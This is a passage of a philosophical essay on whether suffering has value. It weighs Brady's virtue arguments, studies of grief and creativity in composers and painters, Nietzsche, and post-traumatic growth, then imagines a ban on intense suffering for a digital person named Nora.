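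5. Virtue is part of a good life, so some suffering is too.

Remorse, for example, makes a man who has cheated his brother notice what he has done and pushes him to apologise. If he feels fine about it, there is something wrong with him. Brady grants, in a passage quoted in *Suffering and the Primacy of Virtue*, that suffering is always, strictly speaking, intrinsically bad, but he thinks that being pained by one's own wrongdoing is a good way of relating to it. As in Moore's organic wholes, the bad part stays bad while belonging to something good. The same paper considers Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, an ideal of human strength, grieving for a friend, and doubts that the grief could be good in itself even for him, which Brady can accept.

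Step 3 needs the most defence. Amy Coplan and Heather Battaly's *Enough Suffering*, part of a 2021 symposium on Brady's book in the Journal of Value Inquiry, argues that a conscientious person *wants* to feel remorse when she has done wrong. If she wants the unpleasant experience, she doesn't want it to stop, so by Brady's own definition she isn't suffering. Brady replies in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (2021) that remorse a criminal didn't mind would hardly be serious enough to count as repentance. The repentant criminal wants the feeling to stop, but at a higher level he welcomes being in a state he minds so much. Clara might be in the same position if she hated her grief and still refused the drug.

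Brady also discusses children who lose a parent. Coplan and Battaly think children can learn virtue through play, poetry and music, with some discomfort but no suffering. Brady finds this unrealistic, and asks whether we are to imagine that a well-educated child wouldn't suffer when her mother or father died. Few of us would want a child to take the death calmly, probably because we would suspect that she didn't love her parent or hadn't understood that the parent was gone. If we knew that she did love her parent and had understood, it is less clear that we should want her to suffer as well.

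Brady also supports step 3 by arguing that suffering makes us act. Pain makes people protect an injury, and remorse makes them apologise, when a calm belief often wouldn't be enough. This argument fits grief poorly, because nothing Clara does can undo Tom's death. Her grief might move her to look after his elderly mother, but love could do that too. In his summary of the book, Brady says only that suffering does these jobs better than its "feasible competitors", and anyone who could redesign a mind would have more competitors to choose from.

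### Fortitude, compassion and wisdom

Brady also argues that people need suffering to develop other virtues. This is most convincing for fortitude, since nobody can learn to bear hardship without facing any. However, suffering can destroy a person's strength, as Nancy Snow points out in *How Good is Suffering?* (2021). In the film *Cool Hand Luke*, the boss of a prison camp tries to break a prisoner by making him dig a deep hole, fill it in and dig it again. Snow thinks that people probably gain strength from suffering only if they find it meaningful, which usually requires some control over what happens to them. Brady agrees that meaningless suffering is more likely to weaken people, but he notes that some find meaning in it later. If Snow is right, a climb or a vow is a better way to learn fortitude than a bereavement, because the person has chosen it and knows what it is for.

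Brady thinks compassion requires us to be pained by other people's pain, so that we are moved to help. An experiment by Olga Klimecki and colleagues (2014) raises some doubt about this. Volunteers who practised sharing other people's feelings felt worse when they watched videos of people in distress. When the same volunteers later practised wishing others well, they felt better again while watching similar videos. Watching a video is very different from sitting with a dying friend, but the result suggests that people can care about suffering without sharing much of it.

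According to Brady, wisdom comes from reflecting on our lives, and suffering makes us reflect. Coplan and Battaly reply that other motives could also make us reflect. For example, someone might examine her own behaviour for racism simply because she wants to know the truth. Brady concedes a good deal to them and suggests limiting his claim to knowledge of bad things. A person who has never grieved plausibly doesn't fully know what it is to lose someone. But Clara probably learned this when her parents died, so she could take the drug for her grief over Tom without losing that knowledge.

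There is little evidence that suffering makes people more virtuous. In *Suffering, Virtue, and Character*, Wright, Snow and Warren (2020) say that the few studies of character strengths found no measurable link between those strengths and the growth that some people report after trauma. In another study, people who suffered more tended to flourish less later, even after the researchers controlled for symptoms of anxiety and depression. Neither result refutes Brady, who never claimed that suffering is enough to make anyone virtuous. People might need some suffering to become virtuous even if most of it harms them.

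### A world that didn't need these virtues

While reading the book, Stonestreet kept wondering whether a world that never needed compassion or charity would be better than ours. We admire firefighters, but nobody would start fires to have more firefighters to admire.

Brady can reply that he is writing only about "creatures like us", who live in a world where bad things are bound to happen. This protects his conclusion but doesn't help against abolitionists, who want to change both the creatures and the world. Stonestreet suggests another reply, drawing on Brady's discussion of the theologian John Hick, who imagined a world in which God prevented all suffering. Stonestreet thinks that such a world might be better, but that we wouldn't recognise it as ours or its inhabitants as human. This is a reason to be careful, but strangeness isn't a defect in itself. A country where hardly any parents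 bury a child would have seemed very strange to people in 1800.

Grief allows a better reply than either of these. People would have little use for compassion in a world without suffering, but grief is a response to death, which would still happen. Even if nobody had ever suffered, Tom's death would take away the rest of his life and Clara's life with him, and she would need some way of taking that in. Deep sadness would be one way, and Brady hasn't shown that it would have to hurt so much that she wanted it to stop.

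## Whether suffering makes better art

Mozart's mother fell ill while she was with him in Paris, and she died on 3 July 1778. He wrote a stormy piano sonata in A minor there that summer. Many listeners hear grief in it, although nobody knows whether he finished it before or after her death. Suppose it was after. Someone who says that grief made the sonata better could mean three different things:

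- grief caused him to write better music, as a good night's sleep might have done;
- grief taught him something about loss that he couldn't have learned in any other way;
- the struggle to turn grief into music is part of what makes the sonata worth admiring.

If grief is just one cause of good work, a harmless cause might replace it. If good work depends on knowledge that only sufferers can have, suffering would be much harder to replace. And if we admire the struggle behind a work, a sonata that came easily would lack what we admire.

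### Three composers and their letters

The economist Karol Borowiecki (2017), in *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?*, tested whether negative emotion affected the output of Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt. He ran English translations of 1,432 of their letters through a program that calculates the percentage of words in each letter that express negative emotions. Its dictionary lists 499 such words, including "hurt", "grief" and "nervous". Mozart's letters averaged about 1.1%, Beethoven's 1.3% and Liszt's 0.9%. To measure creativity, Borowiecki counted the important works each man composed in the year of the letter, using a selection that two music experts published in 1978. Mozart averaged nine or ten a year, Beethoven five and Liszt fewer than one.

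After Borowiecki controlled for factors such as age, health, marriage and employment, gloomier letters were not clearly associated with more music. But finishing a piece might cheer a composer up, which would hide any tendency for sadness to make him write more. Borowiecki therefore looked at sadness with a cause unrelated to music, the unexpected deaths of twelve relatives. Mozart lost both parents and four babies, Beethoven lost his parents and a brother, and Liszt lost his father and two adult children.

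In the year after a death, negative words rose by about 0.87 percentage points, which nearly doubled them. Borowiecki's estimates imply that the composers also wrote about 2.2 more important works a year than expected. If all the extra music came from the extra negative emotion, then

effect of negative emotion = extra works ÷ extra negative words = 2.2 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.5 works per percentage point.

On these figures, a composer whose letters became about 37 per cent more negative would write one more important piece in a year.

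The evidence for this is weaker than the number of letters suggests. All the letters a composer wrote in one year are paired with the same number of compositions, and the result depends on twelve deaths in three families. It also depends on the assumption that a death affects a composer's output only by upsetting him. Borowiecki checked whether money could explain the result instead. The composers didn't write more about money after a death, and the result held when he left out the deaths of fathers, who were usually the breadwinners. But a death can also change where a composer lives, whom he sees and how he spends his evenings, any of which could affect his output.

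Mozart's summer of 1788 shows how hard it is to tell whether suffering makes better art. He entered a symphony in E flat in his catalogue on 26 June, and his baby daughter died three days later. By 10 August he had finished two more symphonies, the G minor and the "Jupiter", which is one of his most jubilant works. Borowiecki counts works by calendar year, and so matches the letters Mozart wrote after her death with all three symphonies, including the one he finished before it. Mozart was also begging a friend for loans that summer, so he had another reason to work fast.

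Borowiecki argues that sadness matters more than anger or anxiety, because only sadness came close to statistical significance (p = 0.052). But he uses the same twelve deaths for all three emotions, so each calculation divides the same 2.2 extra works by the rise in words expressing that emotion. The deaths unsurprisingly raised sad words most reliably, but we can't tell from this which emotion produced the music, or whether any of them did.

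### Paintings made in mourning

In *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity* (2017), Graddy and Lieberman asked much the same question about painters and got nearly the opposite answer. They compared the dates when relatives and close friends of 33 French and 15 American artists died with more than 12,000 painting prices and the collections of five major museums. According to INFORMS's *Tortured artists torture their wallet* (2017), paintings from the year after a death sold for about 35 per cent less than the same artist's other work. Whether the artist had lost a parent, a sibling or a friend made no significant difference. The museums were also less likely to own paintings from that year.

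*Death, Bereavement, and Creativity* is more cautious about the prices than the press release. Its abstract reports "some evidence" that prices are lower, and no evidence that a death makes an artist more creative. The two economists' explanation is that people do their best work in a state of absorbed concentration, which psychologists call flow, and grief keeps interrupting it.

Price is an odd measure of artistic quality, because someone buying a picture for the dining room may prefer a sunny garden to a deathbed even if the deathbed is the better painting. The museum result is harder to explain this way, though museums get many of their pictures from private owners. Hyperallergic's *"Tortured" Artists Are Actually Less Creative, Study Suggests* adds that the painters were all Western and nearly all men, and that biographies don't record every death.

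Picasso is the obvious counterexample. After his friend Carles Casagemas shot himself in February 1901, Picasso spent about three years on the mournful Blue Period pictures, which are now among his most famous. But one painter can easily go against the average, and most of the Blue Period came after the single year in which Graddy and Lieberman found a drop in prices. Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity* reports that prices in later years showed no such drop. Perhaps grief spoils an artist's work at first and gives her something to paint later, but nobody seems to have found a later gain that would make up for the bad year.

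These results don't strictly contradict Borowiecki's, since grief might affect composers differently from painters, or increase the number of works while lowering their average value. But the sample of painters is much larger, and the composers' result could have been different if one or two of the twelve deaths had fallen in a less productive year. Graddy told The Independent that her finding was "a happy result", because it would be awful if people had to lose someone to be creative.

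### Mental illness and creative work

People who believe in the tortured artist often have in mind suffering that lasts longer than bereavement usually does, such as Virginia Woolf's breakdowns. Kyaga, Landén and colleagues (2012), in *Mental illness, suicide and creativity*, used Swedish national registers to see whether people with mental illnesses are more likely to work in creative professions, which they defined as the arts and university research. They compared each of 1,173,763 patients with ten people of the same sex and year of birth. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the patients' odds of working in a creative profession were twice as high.

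| Diagnosis | All creative professions | Artistic jobs only | Authors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.08 | 1.21 | 2.21 |
| Depression | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Suicide | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Creative people as a whole weren't especially likely to have a mental illness, apart from a slightly higher rate of bipolar disorder, but authors were. That doesn't mean illness made them write well. Somebody who can't keep an ordinary job because of her illness may call herself an author, since she doesn't need an employer to be one. Writing for a living is also lonely and badly paid, which might make people ill. Kyaga and colleagues had no data on the quality of anyone's books. They were also missing occupation data for 47 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia, compared with 12 per cent of the people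 they were matched with.

The findings about relatives are more revealing. Among relatives who did not have schizophrenia themselves, parents of people with the illness had about 1.5 times other people's odds of being in a creative profession, and siblings had about 1.3 times. One possible reason is that some families share an unusual way of connecting ideas, which helps with creative work when mild and is disabling when severe. If so, the illness would be a bad side effect of the talent, and an abolitionist could hope to remove the illness and keep the talent.

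Some artists doubt that their suffering could be removed without harming their art. The painter Edvard Munch reportedly said that his torments were part of him and his art, that treatment would destroy his art, and that he wanted to keep his suffering. By refusing to have it removed, he turned it into chosen suffering. But in 1908 he had a breakdown and spent about eight months in a Copenhagen clinic. He painted for another 35 years, in brighter colours. Many critics prefer the earlier pictures, but treatment may not explain the difference, because he was 45 when he left the clinic and painters often change in middle age.

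The psychiatrist Mogens Schou tested the same worry in 1979 by asking 24 artists with manic depression how lithium had affected their work. Twelve said they produced more on the drug, six noticed no change and six produced less. The study is close to a direct test of the substitution question, though it is small and relies on the artists' own judgement. Most reported no loss of output. The other six faced a real choice between treatment and producing more, and I would be reluctant to make it for them. Karolinska Institutet (2012), where Kyaga worked, quotes a view that would suit these six, that doctor and patient should agree on "what is to be treated, and at what cost".

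### What Nietzsche thought pain had taught him

Friedrich Nietzsche gave up his professorship at Basel in 1879, when he was 34, because of headaches, vomiting and failing eyesight. In *Ecce Homo*, he recalls thinking with unusual clarity during a three-day headache, and says he could not have reached such thoughts in better health. In the preface he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, he doubts that great pain makes people "better" but is sure that it makes them "more profound".

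His earlier book *Daybreak* suggests what he thought pain had taught him. In section 114, he writes that a person in terrible pain looks at the world coldly and loses the comforting illusions that usually surround things. This is a claim about knowledge, and plenty of people who have been seriously ill would agree with it. But things also look cold and worthless to someone with severe depression, and we don't normally conclude that she sees them properly. Pain might remove an illusion or produce one, and the sufferer can't tell which just from how convincing her view feels.

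In section 338 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche complains that people who want to relieve suffering out of pity see only that a man is in distress. They don't know what the distress is doing for him, such as helping him get over an old wound or leave part of his past behind. They want to help quickly, and it doesn't occur to them that he may personally need some misfortune. Nietzsche compares happiness and unhappiness to twins who either grow up together or stay small together.

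This is a good argument against forcing relief on anyone, but it gives little reason to recommend suffering. If outsiders can't know what a man's distress means to him, they can't know that it is doing him good either, and sometimes it does him none.

Section 225 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) is much bolder. Nietzsche says that people who measure the value of things by pleasure and pain want to abolish suffering, whereas he and those like him would rather have it greater and worse than it has ever been. He claims that only the discipline of great suffering has raised humanity to where it is. He sees each human being as both a creature and a creator, like a block of stone and the sculptor working on it, and thinks pity protects the creature from being shaped.

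Great suffering has come before nearly everything people have done, so the fact that it came before every great achievement doesn't show that it helped. Every great artist before the 1840s also lived without modern anaesthesia, and nobody thinks that made their art great. We also can't read the books that suffering stopped people from writing. Nietzsche himself looked for relief, moving between the Alps and the Mediterranean to find a climate that suited him and taking strong drugs to sleep. It is admirable that he made such remarkable use of an illness he couldn't get rid of, but that is no reason to want one.

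### Whether only sufferers can know

Brady (2019), in *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom*, quotes that section of Nietzsche and tries to explain how suffering could lead to insight. He thinks unpleasant emotions hold our attention on whatever is wrong until we understand it better, and also make us look for lessons in our own lives. He cites three studies by Nic Weststrate and Judith Glück, who found that people who examined their difficult experiences in this way tended to be wiser. People don't examine happy events in the same way, and Brady suggests this is because they don't like to think about how easily those events might not have happened. For example, a man who met his wife by chance in a crowded pub doesn't like to dwell on what would have happened if he had turned up ten minutes later.

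Brady concludes that suffering is probably necessary for wisdom. The studies can't show this, because nobody in them had lived without suffering, and wise people may be more inclined to examine their lives. Pain such as toothache also focuses attention, but mostly on the pain itself.

Artists may be able to know about a kind of suffering without going through it. Stephen Crane's novel *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895) is about a frightened young soldier in the American Civil War. Many readers assumed that Crane was a veteran, but he was born six years after the war ended and had never seen a battle. He said he had learned about the rage of conflict on the football field. His example shows that a writer who has felt ordinary fear can imagine a soldier's fear in battle, but not that a person who had never suffered could have written the book, since Crane must have been frightened at some point.

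Some books matter to readers partly because the author lived through what they describe. Primo Levi's *If This Is a Man*, about his year in Auschwitz, is one of them. If someone had invented it, the same sentences would not be testimony. Levi's suffering therefore has a kind of constitutive value, since it is part of what makes the book valuable. The book still doesn't come close to justifying Auschwitz, so suffering can be essential to something valuable without being worth it.

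### Growth after bad and good events

If suffering regularly gave people important insights, one might expect it to change them in ways psychologists could measure. Many psychologists believe in post-traumatic growth, which means ending up better off in some respect than before the trauma. A bereaved father has recovered when he gets his friendships back, and he has grown if he comes to value his friends more than he ever did and the friendships become closer as a result.

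*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) reports that between 58 and 83 per cent of people say they have grown after something terrible. On the standard questionnaire, people say, for example, whether they feel closer to others because of what happened. This is hard to know, because they have to judge how close they are to people now, remember how close they were before, work out the difference, and decide how much of it the event caused. When Patricia Frazier and her colleagues (2009) measured people before and after a trauma, the growth people reported matched the measured change only for spirituality, and people tended to overestimate how much they had developed. Some researchers now call such findings "largely illusory", according to Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth*.

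Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies, with 98,436 people, that measured people at several points in time instead of asking them how they had changed. They included happy events as well as bad ones, because people also say they have grown after becoming parents or grandparents. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of control over their lives tended to improve after both kinds of event. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events had a stronger effect than good ones.

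They found no growth in meaning or spirituality after either. This is a problem for the view that suffering makes life meaningful. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't been through the event changed about as much as those who had, so some of the apparent growth may just be what happens as people get older.

A defender of suffering could answer that these are averages, and that a few people might grow enormously while others are badly harmed. She could also say, correctly, that questionnaires about self-esteem don't measure what Nietzsche meant by profundity, since a person can understand life better and feel worse about himself. But she would then have to give up the survey evidence on her own side and rely on the testimony of people like Nietzsche. After many years of headaches, he had a strong reason to believe that they had done him some good.

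### Whether resistance has to hurt

In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Reginster argues that Nietzsche's will to power is a desire to overcome resistance, a reading that doesn't depend on suffering having good effects. A composer with this desire wants to finish her string quartet, but she also wants finishing it to be hard. If it came out perfectly on the first attempt, she would have the quartet without having overcome anything. Once she has solved its problems, she needs new ones, so she starts another, harder piece.

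Someone who values overcoming resistance must, to be consistent, also want there to be resistance. On Reginster's reading, Nietzsche understands suffering as the experience of resistance to what we want. So this composer must want some suffering as part of the good she is after, and can't merely accept it as a condition of getting that good. This is the most interesting defence of suffering in Nietzsche, and it resembles Gwen Bradford's view of why difficult climbs are achievements.

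Much of the argument depends on how one defines suffering. In Michael Brady's sense, people who face great difficulty aren't suffering if they don't want it to stop. Igor Stravinsky said in his lectures on composing that the more obstacles he put around himself, the freer he felt. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent seven years working on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret, and later told a television interviewer that he had loved every minute, despite the setbacks. But after he announced a proof in 1993, a referee's question exposed a gap, and he spent about another year trying to fix it under public scrutiny. He said he had no wish to repeat that experience.

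The theorem was hard for him throughout, so difficulty can't be what made the last year so much worse. The difference seems to have been exposure and the fear of failing in public. If Reginster's Nietzsche only wants people to have hard problems, seven happy years of hard problems ought to satisfy him, and a ban on intense suffering would hardly prevent them.

Wiles's proof would be just as beautiful if his last year of work on it had been as pleasant as the first seven. One could reply that the last year was more impressive because he kept going when he hated it. But this is the value of endurance again, which mattered so much on the mountain, and it belongs more to Wiles than to his proof.

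Art may differ from mathematics here, because we sometimes admire a work partly as something a person did. Knowing that Beethoven was almost completely deaf when he finished the Ninth Symphony makes many people admire it more. They are probably admiring him, since a listener who had never heard of his deafness wouldn't be missing anything in the music. If we count the composing as part of the work, his deafness made it a greater feat, but he would have preferred to keep his hearing.

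Beethoven struggled with both his deafness and his music, but he treated the two struggles differently. In 1802 he wrote to his brothers that his deafness had brought him close to suicide and that only his art had held him back. He saw doctors and tried ear trumpets, and would surely have accepted a cure. He also spent years on his only opera, *Fidelio*, revising it twice and writing four overtures for it. In 1814 he complained that it would earn him a martyr's crown. He could have given up the opera at any time, but he went back to it. If someone had spared him the work by handing him a perfect, finished *Fidelio*, it would not have been his own opera.

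## A digital person under a ban with no exception for chosen suffering

Beethoven could go back to *Fidelio* as often as he liked, however miserable it made him. Under the absolute ban, a digital composer would have to stop once her misery became intense. No country has such a law, and people who worry about digital suffering have mostly proposed other measures.

### What people have proposed so far

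The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears that conscious machines could come to outnumber humans and that many of them would suffer, perhaps in ways we couldn't recognise. He also thinks companies might find suffering useful, because a machine that can't switch off its distress may learn faster. Under his ban, nobody would create the digital person who might want an ordeal. Metzinger leaves open how long the ban should last, since he wants research on suffering to refine it and says this could end it early or extend it. (Roman Krzanowski objects in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) that the argument rests on a category error.)

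In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggest minimum standards to adopt if digital minds exist. For example, the law could require that a conscious digital mind be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. They also raise the possibility of a right against torture and a right to be turned off. These measures would help a digital person escape suffering without stopping her from choosing it.

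Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 who replied thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to build institutions and learn to design happier minds. Some objected that a temporary moratorium might never end. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that 69 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported banning sentient AI.

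A few advocates would let people create digital minds only if those minds never felt worse than neutral. Their proposal comes closest to the absolute ban, but they mainly worry about what creators and owners might do to digital minds. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that explicitly forbids a digital person from choosing to suffer, so the absolute ban is hypothetical.

At least one paper on mistreating digital minds acknowledges that some suffering may be worth having. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain made by a company that uses fear, deception and memory erasure to make her safe and useful. They condemn this treatment, but note that one can accept that some suffering is good on balance, as when a runner's suffering enhances her achievement. They don't argue for this view, and mention it only to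 show that a reader can object to what the company does to Emma without thinking all suffering is wrong.

Some definitions of suffering might exempt chosen ordeals by accident. Metzinger defines negative experience as whatever a conscious system would avoid, or rather not go through, if it had a choice. A digital climber who chooses to go ahead arguably has no negative experience in this sense. Agarwal and Edelman's *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) describes suffering as a bad feeling that the sufferer can't escape simply by wishing it away, so a climber with a working off switch wouldn't be suffering. She would be suffering under Brady's definition, which the absolute ban follows, because she can badly want her thirst to stop and still not use the switch.

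### How engineers could remove the suffering

Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, feels some of its states as bad, and cannot experience those states as mere representations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) restates his conclusion that engineers could remove the risk of artificial suffering by reliably blocking any one of these four conditions.

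A person who wants to climb a mountain would care a lot about which condition for suffering the engineers blocked. Without consciousness or a self, there would be nobody to do the climbing. If she experienced her thirst as a mere representation, she would be like someone who dreams of drowning and knows she is dreaming. Adjusting how bad the thirst feels would be much less drastic, particularly if the engineers only set a ceiling. Her thirst could then become thoroughly unpleasant but would stop getting worse just short of intense suffering.

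Even a ceiling on suffering would change the parts of the climb that never reach it. Someone who knows she can't feel much worse has less to dread, and dread of the next day is part of what makes people turn back. But let's suppose the ceiling works perfectly and has no side effects on the rest of her mind.

### Five things Nora wants to do

Nora is a digital copy of an Irish composer who climbed mountains and went to Mass. She lives in a simulated world and has a simulated body that gets cold, hungry and tired. Nobody has trained or pressured her to want hardship.

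She decides to climb a copy of the west face of Gasherbrum IV as Kurtyka did, with little food and no fixed ropes. The best permitted substitute is the same climb with the ceiling in place. It is just as difficult, and unlike a climb in Pearce's world, it lets her be frightened, thirsty and sorry that she came. But she can't carry on while desperate to stop. That is a small loss if she climbs mainly for the movement and the view, and a large one if she climbs to learn what she can endure.

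Nora would lose other things even without a ban. If she falls, the people who run her world can restart her from a copy saved that morning, and she loses only a day. Kurtyka could also say that his thirst came with the mountain, whereas Nora is thirsty because a designer decided that simulated bodies should feel thirst. In this she is more like the kavadi carriers.

She could bring back some of the danger by deleting her saved copies. The absolute ban wouldn't stop her, because a sudden death needn't involve any suffering. The law would then let her risk her life on the wall but forbid her three days of terrible thirst. A negative utilitarian might accept this, but most people would think the law had its priorities backwards.

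While her human brother Colm is seriously ill, Nora wants to promise God that, if he recovers, she will approach a shrine on her knees until she can hardly bear it. Pilgrims at Fátima in Portugal walk on their knees, though usually not to that point. The ban still allows her many milder penances. At Lough Derg in Ireland, for example, pilgrims spend three days on an island, mostly barefoot. They stay awake for 24 hours and eat one meal a day of dry toast or oatcakes with black tea or coffee. The Catholic Church also lets a person who has made a private vow replace what she promised with something equally good or better. So Nora could probably find a vow she considered just as serious.

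But Nora's vow is harder to replace because she is digital. Chased-by-Bears offered his flesh at the Sun Dance because his body was the only thing that was really his. Reloading the file would undo any wound to Nora's knees, so a wound would be a poor gift. She has little to offer except her time and what she is willing to feel, and the ban limits what she may feel. She could still promise to look after strangers for a year, which many priests would prefer.

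The ban would hardly affect Nora's fasting. On Good Friday the Church asks most adults to eat one full meal and two small ones, which isn't agonising. Being digital weakens the point of her fast much more, because she doesn't need food. Her hunger isn't a sign of any danger, and her fasting leaves no more food for anyone else. She might do better to give up something she does need, such as computing power. If she ran at half speed during Lent and gave the rest to digital persons who couldn't afford enough, she would miss half of what her friends did in those weeks. That would be a real sacrifice without intense suffering. The ban would rule out only long and agonising fasts, and it might help her if her wish for one was turning into an illness.

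Colm recovers but dies a few years later. Clara, the widow with the two hypothetical drugs, could refuse them, but Nora can't refuse the ceiling on her grief. Her grief reaches it on the first night and gets no worse. She still loves Colm, knows he is dead, and can cry for as long as she wants. If deep sadness is enough to take in a death, she has everything she needs to take in his.

But she also knows that lawmakers who never met Colm decided how much she could grieve for him. She might resent this even if their limit suits her, just as a widow might resent a neighbour who told her to stop crying when she was about to stop. If Colm had left a saved copy of himself, Nora might not know whether to mourn at all, though that problem would come from copying and not from the ban. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the unsolved question of what counts as death for a being that people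 can restart with its memories intact.

Finally, she writes a string quartet in his memory. The ban removes despair but leaves sorrow, failed drafts and difficult musical problems. Since the evidence that suffering improves art is weak, the quartet will probably be no worse without despair. The greater threat to her work is that a program may be able to write a better quartet in a second, which might make her wonder why she should bother.

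### Purpose when hardship is optional

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this last worry. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do every job better than people do and people can reshape their bodies and minds. Many leisure activities, like jobs, would lose their usual point. Someone who jogs to stay fit has no reason to jog if a pill works just as well, and someone who can add Spanish directly to her memory doesn't need to study it.

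Bostrom thinks people could still live very well in such a world. They could have enormous pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also create artificial purposes by adopting goals that only their own efforts can achieve. A golfer, for example, wants to hit the ball into the hole, so a machine that drops it in would not help. Other purposes could come from traditions and from what people want of one another. If Colm's daughter wants a quartet written by her aunt, a program can't write it in her aunt's place.

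None of this requires suffering, so Bostrom's book suggests how Nora's life could keep its purpose under the ban. It also leaves abolitionists with the awkward question of why golfers may accept unnecessary difficulty for a game but Nora may not accept unnecessary thirst for a climb. They can answer that such thirst is bad in itself and difficulty isn't. This is a good reason to expect more justification for an ordeal than for a round of golf, but it doesn't show that no ordeal could be justified.

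In a solved world without a ban, Nora could end her thirst with a thought, so she would have to choose it again every minute. In one respect this tests her will more severely than Kurtyka's was tested on the ledge, since he couldn't have had a drink whatever he decided. But unlike Nora, he had to bear the consequences of his decision to come. She could imitate his position by locking herself out of that choice for eight days. If she changed her mind on the third day, though, she would be left begging for relief that nobody could give her.

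John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and many people who would let Nora climb would forbid the lock for a similar reason. So even a much milder law that allowed ordeals but guaranteed a way out would prevent her from having exactly the experience Kurtyka had.

### Removing only the pain that destroys people

In his essay *Serious Stories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for a middle ground between Pearce's position and the present world. He starts with fiction, where most great stories are full of suffering and a story in which everything goes right is almost unbearable to read. But the best story and the best life are different things, so he doesn't conclude that our lives need suffering too. Most of us don't encounter assassins, for example, and our lives don't feel emptier for it. He also considers whether stories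 might need only striving, not pain.

*Serious Stories* also points out that it is far easier to cause intense pain than equally intense pleasure. Yudkowsky thinks this may be why people who seek intense experiences end up mixing in pain. If Nora climbs for intensity, engineers could offer her a pleasure as strong as the thirst, and she might well prefer it. But if she wants to know whether she can endure something terrible, she won't find out by feeling pleasure.

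Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right that technology could abolish suffering, but he isn't sure that we should want it to. His alternative, which he calls the "path of courage", would remove the pain that grinds people down and make minds harder to damage, though people would still have broken legs and broken hearts. The test is what suffering does to a person, not how intense it is. Kurtyka went on climbing after Gasherbrum IV, so his nights on the ledge would presumably be allowed, but not years of petty drudgery that drove someone towards suicide, even if no single day was agonising.

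Lasting damage seems a better test than intensity for humans, but it works less well for digital persons. If someone tortured Nora and then restored her from a copy saved the day before, the torture would leave no damage, but it would still be a terrible thing to do to her. Lawmakers would also have to ask whether she had agreed to it.

Yudkowsky ends his essay undecided. He admits he may like the path of courage only because it is a smaller change from the world he knows. He also wonders whether children who grew up in that gentler world would want to get rid of broken hearts next.

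### The right to be unhappy

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government keeps people content with conditioning, casual sex and a drug called soma. One of its rulers, Mustapha Mond, tells John, an outsider known as the Savage, about a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenaline. It supposedly gives people all the benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. John says that he likes the inconveniences, and that he wants poetry, freedom and real danger. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond then lists disease, hunger and torture, and John claims the right to those too.

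John wants to live where things like typhoid can happen and people make their own choices about danger and comfort, though he presumably doesn't want to get typhoid himself. Nora might want that freedom too, even if she never used it. Suppose she would have turned down every ordeal, so her life would have been just as comfortable without the ban. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only someone who could have eaten is fasting. In the same way, Nora can't turn down an ordeal that the law forbids, so her comfortable life no longer reflects her own preference for comfort.

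This is a real loss but often a small one. Few people feel deprived when the law forbids something they would never have done. The loss matters more to someone who sees herself as a climber, or who thinks that a promise to God should have no limit.

Pearce has argued in an essay on the novel that Huxley unfairly makes happiness look bad. Soma gives people a shallow contentment, and the government also conditions them from infancy, ranks them by caste and keeps serious art and science from them. John could object to all of this and still have no good objection to being happy. Nora could read Shakespeare under the absolute ban and vote against the government.

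A stronger reply is that an option can harm the person who has it. If digital persons could consent to intense suffering, a company that wanted frightened workers might hire only those who consented, or even design workers who were eager to consent. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma agreed to constant surveillance only because her makers had deceived and brainwashed her, her agreement wouldn't excuse them. Copying makes the problem worse, because a company could make a million copies of a digital person just after she signed a foolish contract and say that every one of them remembers agreeing.

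This is a strong argument for making consent difficult to give. Lawmakers could require a waiting period, an interview with an independent person, a way to stop at any time, and new consent from every copy. The argument supports refusing all consent only if no such checks could distinguish Nora from a worker designed to say yes. That might be true in the early years of digital minds.

Even Huxley's government makes some exceptions. It sends misfits to islands, and the writer Helmholtz Watson asks for one with a bad climate because he thinks he would write better there. Mond won't let John go because he wants to continue the experiment of having him in London. John withdraws to a lighthouse, where he whips himself. Crowds come to watch, and he hangs himself. The crowds wouldn't leave him alone, so he never really had the life he asked for. That is one reply to an abolitionist who says that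 the right to be unhappy did him little good.

### Continuity with human traditions

Nora remembers the climbs, pilgrimages and funerals of the woman she is a copy of. Under the ban, she and later digital persons could only watch the most painful of these. One attraction of the path of courage, according to *Serious Stories*, is that people in that world could still read our stories. A digital person who had never suffered intensely might read Kurtyka's account of the storm as most of us read about weightlessness, with interest but without much idea of how it feels.

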